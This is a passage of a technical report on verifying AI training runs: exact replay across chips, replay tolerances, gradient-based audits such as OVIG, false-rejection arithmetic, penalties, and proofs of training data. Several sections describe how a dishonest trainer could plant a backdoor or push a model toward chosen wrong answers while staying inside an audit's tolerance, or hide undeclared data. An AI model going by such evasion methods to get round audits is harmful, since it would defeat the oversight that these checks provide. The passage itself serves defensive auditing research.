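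These figures exclude the time the trainers spent hashing the model's state at every step. Hashing added about 6 seconds a step, and on six servers it raised the slowdown to about 6.7 times. Donaghy and colleagues expect hashing on the GPU to remove nearly all of this added time. Training in 8 bits also changed the result. Open-1B's final training error was about 2.6, and a 16-bit comparison run differed by about 0.2.

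There is less evidence that the replays work than the design might suggest. The trainers had to restart the run several times and used hashes of the repeated steps to check each restart, but only on the same cluster. Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (*CertiSum*, 2026) note that Donaghy and colleagues claim to support any number of devices but report no replay on a different number. Donaghy and colleagues also don't say how long a replay takes. A typical step took 28 seconds on 48 GPUs, so one H100 would need about 22 minutes per step, and a laptop far longer.

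RepOps is also proprietary. If an auditor checks a run with the trainer's library, an error or backdoor in the library will affect both runs, and the hashes will still match. A fully independent audit would need a second implementation of the same arithmetic, or at least a careful inspection of the first.

### Imitating the trainer's chip

Hawkeye requires no change from the trainer, so it can be used even if the run has already finished on ordinary software, when rounding logs and RepOps are no help. To build it, Badash and colleagues worked out by experiment how a GPU's Tensor Cores do arithmetic, then wrote a program that does the same arithmetic on an ordinary processor.

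Badash and colleagues study one instruction, which multiplies two 16-by-16 blocks of numbers and adds the result to a running total, so each output is the sum of 16 products and one earlier total. To find out which of these 17 terms the chip adds together first, they choose a group of terms and give them values around a million that cancel to zero. They set every other term to about one millionth. If the chip adds the group separately, the large values cancel before the tiny ones are added, and the output is the same as if the group had contained only zeros. If the chip mixes the group with other terms, rounding loses some of the tiny values and the output changes.

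They repeated this for every possible group. They found that NVIDIA's Ampere chips, which include the A100, first add the running total and eight products together, as described earlier, and then add the other eight products in a second stage. Hopper chips, which include the H100, add all 17 numbers at once.

Another test measures how many digits the chip keeps while it adds. The chip adds three products. Two of them, 1 and −1, cancel, and the third is a small power of two. The researchers make the third product smaller until it disappears from the output. On Ampere, the smallest value that still appeared was 2⁻²⁴. Further tests confirmed that the chip cuts off digits that don't fit.

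Published figures for these internal digits differ. Badash and colleagues give 24 bits for Ampere and 25 for Hopper. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments that found 25 for the A100 and 26 for the H100, and Cankaya used measurements that found 26 for the A100. The researchers may just be counting differently. Either way, an auditor should test an emulator against the real chip.

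Hawkeye passed that test, matching the GPU's output exactly on 100,000 random block multiplications. The tests covered Ampere, Hopper and Ada Lovelace chips and 16-bit and 8-bit formats. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025) describes similar models, refined until they matched the chips on 10 million random values. The later work on AMD extends the approach to chips from the MI100 to the MI300X.

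But nobody has yet used Hawkeye to reproduce a whole training step. Badash and colleagues leave even its use inside an existing model to future work, along with convolutions, attention and distributed training. *ReplayAudit* (2026), which proposes a way to audit paid fine-tuning, therefore treats Hawkeye as a building block for verification across different hardware.

The auditor must know which kernel the trainer used as well as which GPU, because a large matrix product uses many thousands of instructions and the kernel determines how they are combined. Badash and colleagues say that the auditor needs to know only the GPU, but that is true of a single instruction, not of a large matrix product.

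*Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) fills part of this gap with matrix kernels written to imitate those in NVIDIA's cuBLAS library. The paper compares the two on 110,813 matrix shapes on a GB300 GPU. The results matched for all but 60 shapes, where a bug made cuBLAS leave out the end of very long sums. An auditor replaying a run that used those shapes would have to reproduce the bug. Both sets of kernels ran on the same chip, so replaying the work on different hardware would still require combining the new kernels with an emulator of the original chip.

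Emulation is also slow. Hawkeye took between 41 and 53 seconds to multiply two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices on an Apple M4 Pro processor. An H100 at its rated speed would need about 0.14 milliseconds, so the emulator is roughly 300,000 times slower. At that rate, the matrix products in one training step of Open-1B would take about half a year. Badash and colleagues have not optimized the program, and they suggest running it on a GPU. For now, an auditor can use it to check one disputed operation but not to replay a segment of training.

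### Making the order irrelevant

CertiSum, the newest of these methods, avoids rounding in most sums. Rhyner and colleagues use MXFP4, a 4-bit format in which a number can be only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with either sign. Each block of 32 numbers shares a power-of-two scale.

Because there are so few possible values, every product in a sum is a whole number of some small unit. GPUs usually add these products in a 32-bit format that can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) exactly. If the products' absolute values add up to less than 2²⁴ units, no partial total needs rounding, so adding the products in any order gives the same answer. If all the blocks had the same scale, the largest product would be 6 × 6 = 36, or 144 units of one quarter, and a chip could add more than 116,000 such products exactly. In practice the scales differ, which lowers the number of products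 that are guaranteed to add exactly.

Adding up the products' sizes for every output would take as much work as the multiplication itself. CertiSum uses a quicker test. If a and b are the two rows of whole numbers being multiplied, then

|a₁b₁| + |a₂b₂| + … ≤ (|a₁| + |a₂| + …) × (the largest |b|)

The software computes the totals and maximum for each row once and reuses them for many outputs. If the right-hand side is below 2²⁴ and the numbers are within the format's range, the chip's ordinary result is exact. Otherwise, the software applies tighter tests, and if those fail, it recomputes the output with more digits. In a 200-step run on educational web text, 24 bits were enough for 99.2% of outputs. CertiSum uses slower, exact kernels for attention and most weight gradients, without trying the shortcut first.

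Rhyner and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a language model with eight billion weights, for 200 steps on AMD's MI350X and NVIDIA's GB200, with one GPU and with four. The training error was identical at every step, and the final weights and optimizer states matched. With the manufacturers' own 4-bit software, the training error typically differed by about 1% between the two chips, and by 20% at most. In another test, on AMD chips only, they changed the number of GPUs and how the work was divided every 40 steps, and the results still matched those of a single GPU.

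With larger inputs, CertiSum took 12–61% longer than a similar 4-bit system without exact sums, and was about as fast as the researchers' 16-bit training or somewhat faster. This slowdown is far smaller than that of Open-1B's method, but the trainer has to accept 4-bit training. The experiments also covered only 200 steps and four GPUs. In the AMD–NVIDIA comparison, the four GPUs divided the work without splitting any single sum, so the researchers tested a change of manufacturer and a split sum separately.

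### What each method requires

| Method | What the trainer must change | What the auditor must know or have | Largest model shown | Chips covered | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rounding logs | Use higher precision, round each layer's output and keep a log | The log, the random numbers and a limit on how far the chips differ | GPT-2, 117 million weights | Three NVIDIA models | Trainer 1.2–1.4 times as long, auditor 1.3–1.7; 20–96 MB per step |
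| RepOps (2025) | Use the library in 32-bit arithmetic | The same library | Llama, 8 billion weights (fine-tuning speed only) | NVIDIA GPUs, with a demonstration on CPUs | About 1.7 to 4.7 times as long in full training |
| RepOps in Open-1B (2026) | Use the library, mostly in 8 bits, and fix the order of sums between GPUs | The library, data and checkpoints | 1.6 billion weights | NVIDIA and Apple GPUs, ordinary processors | 5 to 7 times as long |
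| Hawkeye | Nothing | The GPU model and the exact kernels | None, only matrix products | Three NVIDIA generations | None for the trainer; 41–53 seconds per large product for the auditor |
| CertiSum | Train in 4 bits with exact sums | The same operations and number format | Qwen3-8B, 8 billion weights, 200 steps | One AMD and one NVIDIA model | 12–61% longer than inexact 4-bit training on larger inputs |

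Among these methods, only RepOps and CertiSum have results from distributed training. Open-1B is the largest case, but it split only the data and the storage of the model across its 48 GPUs. In a test on four GPUs, CertiSum also handled splits within individual sums. Both experiments were far smaller than the 32,000-GPU job described earlier, and neither model sends tokens to separate experts as DeepSeek-V4 does.

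Matching the trainer's hardware still adds much less overhead than reproducing the same bits on different hardware. Rhyner and colleagues list an overhead of 2% for the deterministic mode of Megatron Core, NVIDIA's library for training large models, which gives the same bits only on an identical set-up. They also cite EasyScale, a 2023 system whose overhead, measured on image models, was under 1% on one type of GPU and 236% across different types. A regulator that expects to replay large runs may therefore save money by requiring trainers to use deterministic software and by keeping access to the same chips.

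## If the results cannot match exactly, how much difference should an auditor accept?

An auditor who cannot reproduce the trainer's results exactly must decide how large a difference to accept as numerical drift. Suppose the auditor's replay of a segment ends between 1 and 4 units from the trainer's checkpoint, on some measure of distance, when the trainer is honest, and 3 units away when the trainer has secretly skipped a few batches. Any tolerance low enough to catch the skipped batches would also reject some honest trainers. No tolerance works while the two ranges overlap, so the auditor first needs a measure of difference that separates honest training from cheating.

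### Comparing weights

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed the scheme on which much later work builds. They wanted to settle disputes over who had trained a model, and to check work that a company farms out to other people's machines. The trainer saves the weights every k steps and logs the settings, which examples went into each batch, and hashes of those examples. The auditor loads the weights from step t, repeats the next k steps with the logged batches, and accepts the segment if

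d(W′ₜ₊ₖ, Wₜ₊ₖ) ≤ δ

W stands for the trainer's weights, W′ for the auditor's, and δ for the tolerance. The distance d can be the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of squared differences between corresponding weights.

The tolerance must be larger than the largest error an honest replay produces, but smaller than the distance between the weights of two models that separate parties trained from scratch on the same data. For ResNet-20, a small image classifier, Jia and colleagues measured this upper limit at 71.4. An honest replay of a single step differed from the original by about 0.1% of that limit. But when they repeated the whole run of 78,000 steps with the same starting weights and batches, the difference was 95.5% of the limit. PyTorch's deterministic settings reduced this to 57%, but lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. A tolerance on weights can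 therefore work only over short segments. Saving one checkpoint per epoch (390 steps) kept the error well below the limit.

These runs drifted much further than those of Srivastava and colleagues, in which changing the GPU type moved the weights less than 1% as far as reshuffling the data did. The two groups used different software and settings, which probably explains most of the difference. An auditor can't reuse a tolerance from someone else's experiment. Even for one type of image model, Nguyen and colleagues found calibrated tolerances ranging from 5% to 84% of the distance the weights travelled in a segment.

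Jia and colleagues suggest the law might set acceptable ranges for δ. But they say that δ depends on the hardware, the model's design, the dataset, the checkpoint interval and the training settings, so a number written into a statute would be wrong for most runs. A law could more sensibly prescribe how to measure δ.

The auditor in Jia and colleagues' scheme uses the log to work out how far the weights moved in each segment, then replays the few segments in each epoch where they moved most. Steps in honest training tend to be small, so a false join between two unrelated stretches of training should stand out as a large jump. In their experiment, an auditor who picked the same number of steps at random would have had a 1 in 390 chance of finding such a join. A trainer who knows the rule can plan around it, so Jia and colleagues suggest adding some random checks. Forgeries have since fooled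 the scheme, and they can take less compute than honest training.

A tolerance on weights also leaves room for misconduct in a real run. *OVIG*, the protocol for paid training services, sets the tolerance δ at the largest distance observed between honest replays. It then tests an attack in which a trainer who knows δ uses all of it to push the model towards chosen wrong answers. With Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion weights, the attack never succeeded when segments were one step long, but it succeeded for 31% of the target answers at 400 steps and for all of them at 2,000. With ResNet-152, a larger image classifier, it succeeded for 60% even at one step. Longer segments let honest runs drift further apart, so the auditor has to raise δ, which gives a dishonest trainer more room.

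### Comparing gradients

An auditor can set the tolerance by calculating the worst rounding error that the floating-point standard allows, or by measuring how much results differ between machines. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods on inference, calculating the limit for each operation in a model and measuring the differences among four GPU types. In language models, the measured differences were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the calculated limits. An attacker who stayed within the calculated limits could still change the output of Qwen3-8B in up to 2.4% of attempts. With the measured limits, no attack succeeded and no honest result failed the check. However, an honest machine that wasn't measured could still exceed those limits.

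*OVIG*, by five of the same researchers, applies measured limits to training. After replaying a segment, the auditor has two sets of weights, the trainer's and the auditor's own. The auditor computes the gradient at each set, using the same batch and machine, and compares the two gradients.

One reason for doing this is that trainers often clip or scale gradients before applying them, which can shrink the mark that a deviation leaves on the weights. Another is that a gradient reflects how much a difference in the weights matters to the training objective. If the weights differ by a small amount ΔW, the gradients differ by approximately

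Δg ≈ H ΔW

where H describes the curvature of the error, meaning how quickly its slope changes as each weight moves. Suppose two weights each differ by 0.001, and the curvature is 500 for the first and 0.01 for the second. The first entry of the gradient changes by 0.5 and the second by 0.00001. A distance between weights would treat the two differences as equally serious.

The auditor also avoids reducing the comparison to one number. Suppose a model's gradient has a million entries. In one replay, every entry differs by 0.001. In another, a single entry differs by 1 and the rest match exactly. The Euclidean distance is 1 in both cases, although the first looks like rounding and the second looks like tampering. Percentiles distinguish them, because the median and largest differences are both 0.001 in the first replay but 0 and 1 in the second.

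### How honest replays set the boundary

Before the trainer starts, the client (or someone it appoints) trains honestly for a short stretch and replays each segment on several kinds of GPU. The *OVIG* experiments used ten, nine from NVIDIA and one from AMD. For every entry of the gradient, the client records the largest difference that appeared on any GPU in any segment. It then lists these differences at 23 percentiles, from the 1st to the 100th. It makes a second list the same way for relative differences, dividing each difference by the size of the entry. The client multiplies every value by three as a safety margin and publishes both lists, which together form the boundary.

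For example, if the measured values at the 50th, 90th and 100th percentiles were 2, 5 and 20 millionths, the published limits would be 6, 15 and 60. A segment with differences of 4, 16 and 30 would fail, because 16 is above the 90th-percentile limit of 15.

Calibrating early takes little compute. In these experiments it was also cautious, because honest gradient differences were largest at the start and then shrank. Adding more calibration steps changed the main percentiles by at most 7.3%.

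Once the trainer has committed to its checkpoints, a random draw decides which segments to audit. Each member of a committee of auditors then does the following:

1. Check the opened checkpoints against the trainer's commitment.
2. Load the checkpoint at the start of the segment and replay the steps to its end.
3. Check that the optimizer state, if there is one, is consistent with the trainer's.
4. Compute the two gradients at the end of the segment.
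5. Compare their differences with both lists at all 23 percentiles, and reject the segment if any value is over its limit.

The committee decides by majority vote. Comparing every entry in a 24.9-million-weight part of Qwen3-4B took 7.3 seconds. A random sample of 200,000 entries took 0.04 seconds and gave nearly the same percentiles.

### What the tests found

The researchers tested Qwen3-4B, ResNet-152, BERT-large (an older language model) and the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. To measure false rejection, they used single-step segments and left out the safety margin. They calibrated on the first 100 steps of each run and checked the next 3,000, all of which were honest. Stable Diffusion had the highest false rejection rate, with 13 of its 3,000 segments exceeding the limits on relative differences (0.433%). One segment exceeded the limits on absolute differences, so the combined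 rate could be as high as 0.467% if it was not one of the 13.

The threefold margin should lower these rates, and the researchers saw no false rejections when they used it in the shortcut tests described below. But the margin was not always wide enough when the training data changed. A boundary calibrated on mathematics problems rejected 11 of 1,000 honest segments (1.1%) when the model was training on general instructions. The reverse change caused no rejections. Changing which layers the trainer adapted, or the maximum input length, caused at most one rejection in 1,000, and changing the auditor's GPU caused none.

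To test detection, the researchers altered 200 of the 1,000 segments in each run, using four shortcuts: leaving out a tenth of each batch, reusing an old gradient, computing at lower precision than declared, and changing some of the inputs. *OVIG* caught every altered segment. With single-step segments, the average difference ranged from 700 to two million times the limit, depending on the model and the shortcut. The differences produced by honest and dishonest training do not overlap, at least for these crude shortcuts.

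A trainer who knows the boundary and stays inside it is a harder case. With no check in place, the trainer changed 86% of the targeted answers in Qwen3-4B and all of them in ResNet-152 and BERT-large. When it had to stay within the boundary, it changed none, even with segments of 2,000 steps. An ordinary benchmark would have been little help in detecting the changes. In a related test, ResNet-152's accuracy fell only from 93.14% to 93.06% although all ten targeted answers had changed.

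However, the main version of this test lasted only 100 steps. In those steps, the push that the boundary allowed moved the typical target in Qwen3-4B about 1/70,000 of the way to the wrong answer. If the movement continued at that rate, a million steps would take the target about a seventh of the way. It may well not build up so steadily, but only a longer experiment could show whether it does.

The checks add an estimated 14.3% to the computation of unverified training, excluding calibration. The estimate is for a million-step run that updates 24.9 million of Qwen3-4B's weights, with a committee of five checking 5% of the segments, each 2,000 steps long. In the same example, the stored evidence shrinks from about 100 terabytes to 50 gigabytes, a 1,996-fold reduction.

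The saving is less impressive than it sounds because it is measured against a trainer who saves a checkpoint after every step, which would mean 1,000,001 checkpoints instead of 501. The example also uses a plain update rule with no optimizer state. A trainer who updated all four billion weights with Adam would need about 48 gigabytes per checkpoint, or 24 terabytes for all 501.

### What the method takes for granted

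Whoever calibrates the boundary can loosen it. Because the limits come from the largest difference on any GPU, a single faulty card among the ten could raise them for every later audit. *OVIG* makes the calibration public so that the committee can check it, but this relies on most of the committee being honest. In a committee of five, three members acting together could clear a dishonest trainer or convict an honest one.

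The protocol also requires the starting model and the dataset to be public, and the trainer must hand over the checkpoints for any segment the draw selects. The protocol does not keep the data confidential during an audit. This may suit a client adapting an open model with material it doesn't mind sharing, but would not suit a company training its main product.

The protocol also covers only deviations that show up in gradients. By the formula above, a change to the weights hardly alters the gradient if it lies in a direction where the error is nearly flat for the batch in use. A backdoor responds to inputs that the batch probably does not contain, so a clever trainer might look for such a direction. The informed trainer in the test could choose how strongly to tamper but could not search for flat directions. The protocol also does not cover tampering with the optimizer state.

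Most of the experiments use fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model, and many update only one small part of the model. (One test updated about a billion weights of Qwen3-4B, and honest replays stayed within the limits.) Training from scratch changes all the weights, usually by larger steps and for much longer, which could affect how far an honest replay drifts. Trainers commonly start with very small steps and then increase them, so the first 100 steps may show less drift than later ones. Large runs also have sudden jumps in the error, during which an honest replay might cross a boundary calibrated early in the run. Jia and colleagues did train from scratch, but only small image classifiers. Nobody has yet shown that a boundary calibrated in the first steps of a large language model's training would still be right months later, or on a cluster of thousands of chips.

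### How often an honest trainer fails

The false rejection rates above are for one segment, whereas an audit covers many. If each honest segment fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n segments fails is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a check wrongly rejects one honest segment in 200 (p = 0.005) and a single rejection is enough to flag a trainer, an audit of 100 segments would flag an honest trainer with probability 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%.

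The arithmetic applies to *OVIG* too, because one failed segment is enough to trigger the penalty. Its cost example audits 25 segments. An honest trainer would fail that audit about 10% of the time at the 0.433% rate, and about 24% at the 1.1% rate. *OVIG* calculates the trainer's deposit by assuming that an honest trainer fails the whole audit only 0.5% of the time. For that to hold, no more than about one honest segment in 5,000 could fail. The safety margin may achieve this when the calibration fits the run, but showing it with 95% confidence would take about 15,000 independent honest segments with no failures. Each segment would also have to be 2,000 steps long, as in the cost example, rather than a single step, as in the main test.

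Other schemes have similarly thin evidence. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes a check for privacy-preserving training. It gives an exact formula for the chance that the check wrongly stops an honest run, but estimates that chance from only one held-out run.

What a failed audit means also depends on how common cheating is. Suppose a regulator audits 1,000 trainers, 100 segments each, and 10 of them have cheated throughout their runs, so that they are certain to fail. Honest segments fail at the rate of 1 in 200. The regulator can choose how many failed segments count as a finding of misconduct:

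| Failed segments required | Honest trainers flagged, out of 990 | Share of flagged trainers who cheated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 390 | 2.5% |
| 2 | 89 | 10% |
| 3 | 14 | 42% |
| 4 | 2 | 86% |

Requiring more failures protects honest trainers, but it also lets through anyone who tampered with only a few segments, which may be enough to plant a backdoor.

The table assumes that honest failures are independent, which they probably aren't. When the researchers tested three boundaries on one honest run, each rejected exactly one segment, apparently the same one. An honest trainer with unusual data might fail several times for a single reason, so four failures would be much weaker evidence than the table implies. Repeating a failed check in the same way may also only repeat the mistake.

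Extra checks don't make up for a tolerance that is too loose. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) argues that in AI workflows, if fabricated results typically fall on the accepted side of a fixed threshold, taking more samples will not expose them.

### What a penalty would need

In *OVIG*, a trainer who fails loses its payment and some or all of a deposit. The researchers justify this by its effect on incentives. Honest work pays better than cheating if

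(c − f)(R + L) > S + (1 − c)V

where c is the chance of catching the cheat, f the chance of failing an honest trainer, R the payment, L the forfeited deposit, S the money that cheating saves, and V whatever else the trainer gains if it gets away with it. As long as c is larger than f, some deposit is large enough.

The deposit may have to be far larger than the one in the paper's example, which is about $493. If a trainer tampers with one segment and the committee checks 5% of all segments, c is 0.05. With f at 0.005 and a backdoor worth $1 million to the trainer, the payment and deposit together would have to exceed about $20 million.

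This reasoning also allows some honest trainers to lose their deposits. That may be tolerable in a private contract, since the trainer knows the risk in advance and can charge for it. But the same reasoning is a poor basis for a regulator's finding of misconduct, after which a company could lose its reputation or its licence. Civil courts commonly ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, and criminal courts require much stronger proof. In the example above, the chance that the trainer cheated is only 2.5% after a single failed segment, which is far below either standard.

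A failed tolerance check is best treated as a reason to look more closely. The auditor can replay the segment on the same GPU model and software that the trainer used. If the trainer used deterministic settings, an honest segment should then match bit for bit, without any tolerance. A mismatch would be much stronger evidence of dishonesty than the failed tolerance check, though a faulty chip in the original run could also have caused it.

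The size of the difference also matters. An honest trainer could easily produce a segment slightly over the limit, but one that is 700 times over, like those in the shortcut tests, is hard to explain by rounding. A contract or regulation that penalizes trainers based on these audits should therefore state how many segments must fail and by how much, what false rejection rate the auditor has demonstrated for a whole audit, and when the trainer can demand an exact replay.

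## Does the auditor need the training data and its exact order?

To replay a run, an auditor needs the same examples in the same order. Reordering the data changes the model far more than changing the chip does, so a tolerance for rounding differences doesn't help if the order is wrong. Some statistical checks need only a sample of the data, but they show less.

### Why the order matters

Each training step starts from the weights that the previous step left, so an example's effect depends on when it comes. Suppose a model has a single weight, w, which starts at 0, and each example moves w halfway towards the example's own value. If the values are 1 and then 3, w goes to 0.5 and then to 1.75. If they come in the opposite order, w goes to 1.5 and then to 1.25.

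In the measurements by Srivastava and colleagues described earlier, changing the data order moved the final weights more than a hundred times as far as changing the GPU type did. An auditor who replays the right data in the wrong order will therefore see a large mismatch even if the trainer was honest.

A trainer can also use the order to cheat. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes earlier research in which an attacker changed only the order of the examples and could slow or stop learning, or teach the model behaviour that the data did not contain. An auditor therefore cannot rule out misconduct by reading every document alone.

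### What the record must contain

The seed alone does not fix the order. To rebuild each batch, the auditor also needs:

- the version of the random generator that turned the seed into numbers
- the code that filtered the documents, cut them into tokens and packed them together, since one missing document can shift every later batch
- the data loader's position at each checkpoint and after each restart

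Suppose the small run of 1,000 steps crashes at step 537 and resumes from the checkpoint at step 500. The next example should be number 16,001. If the loader goes back to number 1, the model sees the early examples twice. Training still produces a working model, but an auditor who continues from example 16,001 will get different weights.

*ReplayAudit* saves the data loader's position, the state of the random number generators and the position in the step-size schedule in every checkpoint. With these records, it replayed 2,100 steps of fine-tuning bit for bit on models with 7 to 14 billion weights.

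A shared seed may not be enough if the chips differ. In the test by Srivastava and colleagues described earlier, an older GPU that they call the T40 generated different numbers from the other four models on lists of 40,961 random integers, and the RTX 2080 Ti did so on lists of 69,633. The seed still fixed the batches and starting weights correctly, so the problem affected only dropout.

A trainer can save the data order itself instead of relying on a generator to reproduce it. A trillion tokens cut into pieces of 4,096 tokens make about 244 million pieces, and storing a four-byte number for each takes about one gigabyte. That is far less than a single checkpoint of a large model, so the trainer has little reason not to keep the order.

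*ReplayAudit* also records a hash of each batch, so the auditor can confirm that a rebuilt batch is the right one. The hash does not show that the batch came from the client's dataset. The full design uses a Merkle tree over the dataset to show this, but the tested version leaves it out.

The trainer has to plan for all this before the run starts. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025), a study of how to delete data from a model by replaying its training, sets four seeds and resets the random number generators before every small portion of a batch. It warns that exact replay is generally impossible for a model trained without such controls and records.

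### Proof of training data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, looked for a way to confirm which data a trainer used without repeating the whole run. They define a proof of training data as a procedure that meets two conditions:

P(accept a transcript that names the true data) ≥ 1 − δ₁

P(reject a transcript that names other data) ≥ 1 − δ₂

Both δ₁ and δ₂ must be well below one half. The second condition must hold against any forgery that is feasible to compute, even one that takes more computation than the original run, whereas Proof-of-Learning had to withstand only forgeries that take less. Choi and colleagues show that their tests catch the forgeries published at the time, but they do not prove that their procedure meets the definition.

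The procedure begins by taking the choice of order away from the trainer. The trainer hashes every example, adds a random number r, and hashes the result to get the seed:

s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r)

The seed then determines both the starting weights and the data order. Changing one bit of one example produces an unrelated order. This blocks forgeries in which the trainer designs examples to push the weights in a chosen direction, because the trainer must choose the data before knowing what the weights will be when each example is used. The number r lets an honest trainer run several experiments on the same data.

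The main test relies on an effect that Choi and colleagues found in language models, which do slightly better for a while on examples they have just seen. For an example d and a checkpoint W, they define

M(d, W) = average error on unseen examples − error on d

and measure how much M changes over a segment. Suppose the average error on unseen examples falls from 3.30 to 3.28 during a segment, while the error on d falls from 3.31 to 3.22. M rises from −0.01 to 0.06, a change of 0.07. Most of the improvement on d is therefore specific to d and not part of the model's general progress.

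Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, with 124 million weights, for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens, and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. On average, M was highest at the checkpoint right after the segment containing the examples, then gradually declined. When the researchers assigned the examples to segments in a false order, the pattern disappeared. They found the same effect in three Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and one billion weights. They chose Pythia because its developer, EleutherAI, publishes the exact data order.

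An auditor can use this effect to check the claimed order. The auditor samples examples from a segment and counts how many show a larger change in M than the median across all the training data. If the claimed order is false, about half should. A count of 65 or more out of 100 would then occur by chance only about 0.2% of the time.

The effect also helps to detect skipped data. If the trainer secretly skipped a share κ of a segment, the skipped examples should score like unseen ones, so 10% of them should fall in the lowest tenth of scores for unseen examples. At least κ × 10% of the whole segment should therefore fall there. If the auditor finds only 1% of the segment in that range, the trainer skipped at most about a tenth of it. With GPT-2, this test distinguished complete segments from segments in which the trainer had skipped 5%, 50% or 95% of the data. The test gives only an upper limit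 on the skipped share, so a high result is a reason to replay the segment but doesn't prove cheating.

The researchers also joined two separate GPT-2 runs after the ninth checkpoint and presented them as one. The later checkpoints showed no memorization of the data from before the join. Fake checkpoints made by averaging two real ones also failed the test.

These tests add about 1.3% to the computing cost of the original run. The auditor takes 1% of the examples and computes the equivalent of four errors for each, and computing an error costs about a third as much as training on an example:

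4 × 0.01 × ⅓ ≈ 0.013

This figure leaves out replay, which the full procedure also requires for suspicious segments and a few random ones. Replaying just one of GPT-2's 18 segments would add another 5.6%.

### What the memory test can miss

Srivastava and colleagues object that the method assumes models temporarily overfit their training data, which may not always happen. The evidence from Choi and colleagues supports the method mainly for larger models. The overfitting was clearer in larger Pythia models, but it weakened near the end of training, when the steps were smaller. In the last checkpoints of the 70-million-weight model, recent examples barely differed from unseen ones, whereas in the billion-weight model the difference was still clear. The experiments covered only language models with at most a billion weights.

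The memory test can work even when the effect on each example is very weak, because it pools many examples and compares the checkpoints just before and after a segment. The main test in the OLMo experiment described earlier had to judge each document separately, so its low detection rate for documents the model had seen once does not contradict these results.

Undeclared additions to the training data are a more serious problem, because an auditor can't test the model's memory of examples the auditor doesn't know about. When Choi and colleagues added 50% more data to one segment of a GPT-2 training run, the memory test showed no difference. But the extra data moved the weights unusually far during that segment, as did adding 5% more data from the code-sharing site GitHub.

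A trainer could hide undeclared data by leaving out the same amount of declared data, but the test for skipped data might catch the omission. It could also temporarily take smaller steps than it reported, and Choi and colleagues leave a defence against that to later work. If the trainer spreads its additions over much of the run, replaying a few random segments should expose them. But in the published version of the paper, Choi and colleagues concede that a modest addition to a few segments would go undetected. The method therefore cannot yet detect a copyright violation or a planted backdoor.

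### Different data can give the same update

Even a successful replay does not prove which data the trainer used. A training step uses the average gradient of a batch, and different batches can have the same average. In the one-weight example, a batch with the values 1 and 3 pulls w towards 2, and so does a batch with two 2s. If the trainer used the first batch but recorded the second, the record would still replay perfectly.

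Thudi and colleagues showed that a trainer can do something similar with standard models, up to a small error. They concluded that a training record cannot formally prove that the trainer did not use a particular example. This matters for the right to be forgotten in European data protection law, because a trainer could claim to have removed someone's data without changing the model.

So far, data forging looks less dangerous in practice than in theory. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, found that substitutes produced by existing methods give updates that differ from the real ones by much more than the numerical drift in an honest rerun, often by several orders of magnitude, so an auditor with a tight tolerance would notice. Exact substitutes may be unlimited in theory, but they must also be valid data (an image, for example,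 can only have pixel values from 0 to 255). Suliman and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that finding valid ones may be infeasible even for simple models.

*The Measure of Deception* (2025) supports this view by calculating that few possible examples would give nearly the same update as a given one. Its analysis covers a single replacement and does not address what a forger could achieve by changing several steps together.

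This is another reason to prefer exact replay, or at least short segments, over a wide tolerance. Some researchers would accept no error at all. Suliman and colleagues consider that unrealistic when the original hardware is unavailable, but methods for reproducing the same bits on different chips make it more reasonable than it was in 2024. Choi and colleagues' seed also makes it harder to substitute data, because a changed dataset would require a different order throughout the run.

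Even exact replay cannot show which of two identical copies of a text the trainer used. If two people hold the same text and one withdraws permission, the trainer can say it used the other's copy. The weights would be the same either way, so the auditor would have to look at contracts and download logs instead.

### Proving that a trainer used nothing else

Showing that a trainer did not use an item is harder than showing that it did, because the auditor needs a complete account of everything that changed the weights. Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023) faced this problem in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, which proposes a public trust that would license data to AI developers, who would promise to train on nothing else.

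To confirm that a developer used its data, the trust would plant secret pairs of inputs and responses in the data, then check whether the model had learned them. A developer could pass this check and still have trained on its own data as well. The trust would therefore also test whether the starting weights were random, which would rule out earlier private training, and replay parts of the run. But Chan and colleagues note that no method of choosing which parts to replay came with a formal guarantee. (Liu and Sharma's certificate, which a later section covers, is an attempt to close this gap.)

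### Data that the auditor cannot obtain

Some data is hard to hand over even if the trainer is willing. A licence may allow a trainer to use material but not to pass it on, and companies may train on private data such as their users' emails. Trainers also have commercial reasons to keep their records secret. Chan and colleagues suggest that the trust could check the records in-house or appoint outside auditors with a legal duty of secrecy.

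Hashes can reduce how much the trainer has to disclose. In Choi and colleagues' scheme, an auditor who has only the hashes of the examples can recompute the seed and check the order. The trainer might then supply the data only on a secure cluster during the audit. Replay still requires the real data, so the trainer must keep it until the audit is over.

A hash can confirm that a file is the original, but it cannot recover a lost file. A list of web addresses cannot replace the files, because pages change and disappear. The public summary of training content that EU law requires cannot replace them either, because it does not list individual batches. If a trainer erases someone's documents on request, nobody can replay the segments that used them.

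*Unlearning at Scale* suggests a way to resolve this conflict. The trainer returns to a checkpoint from before the model saw the deleted documents and repeats the recorded plan without them. This produces a new model whose record no longer depends on the deleted data. If the documents came early in the run, though, the trainer has to repeat most of the training. If the trainer keeps the old model, the auditor should report the affected segments as unchecked.

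### Examples that the model writes itself

In reinforcement learning, the model writes much of the training data during the run. Choi and colleagues say their method does not cover this case, since a trainer can't derive a seed from data it doesn't have yet.

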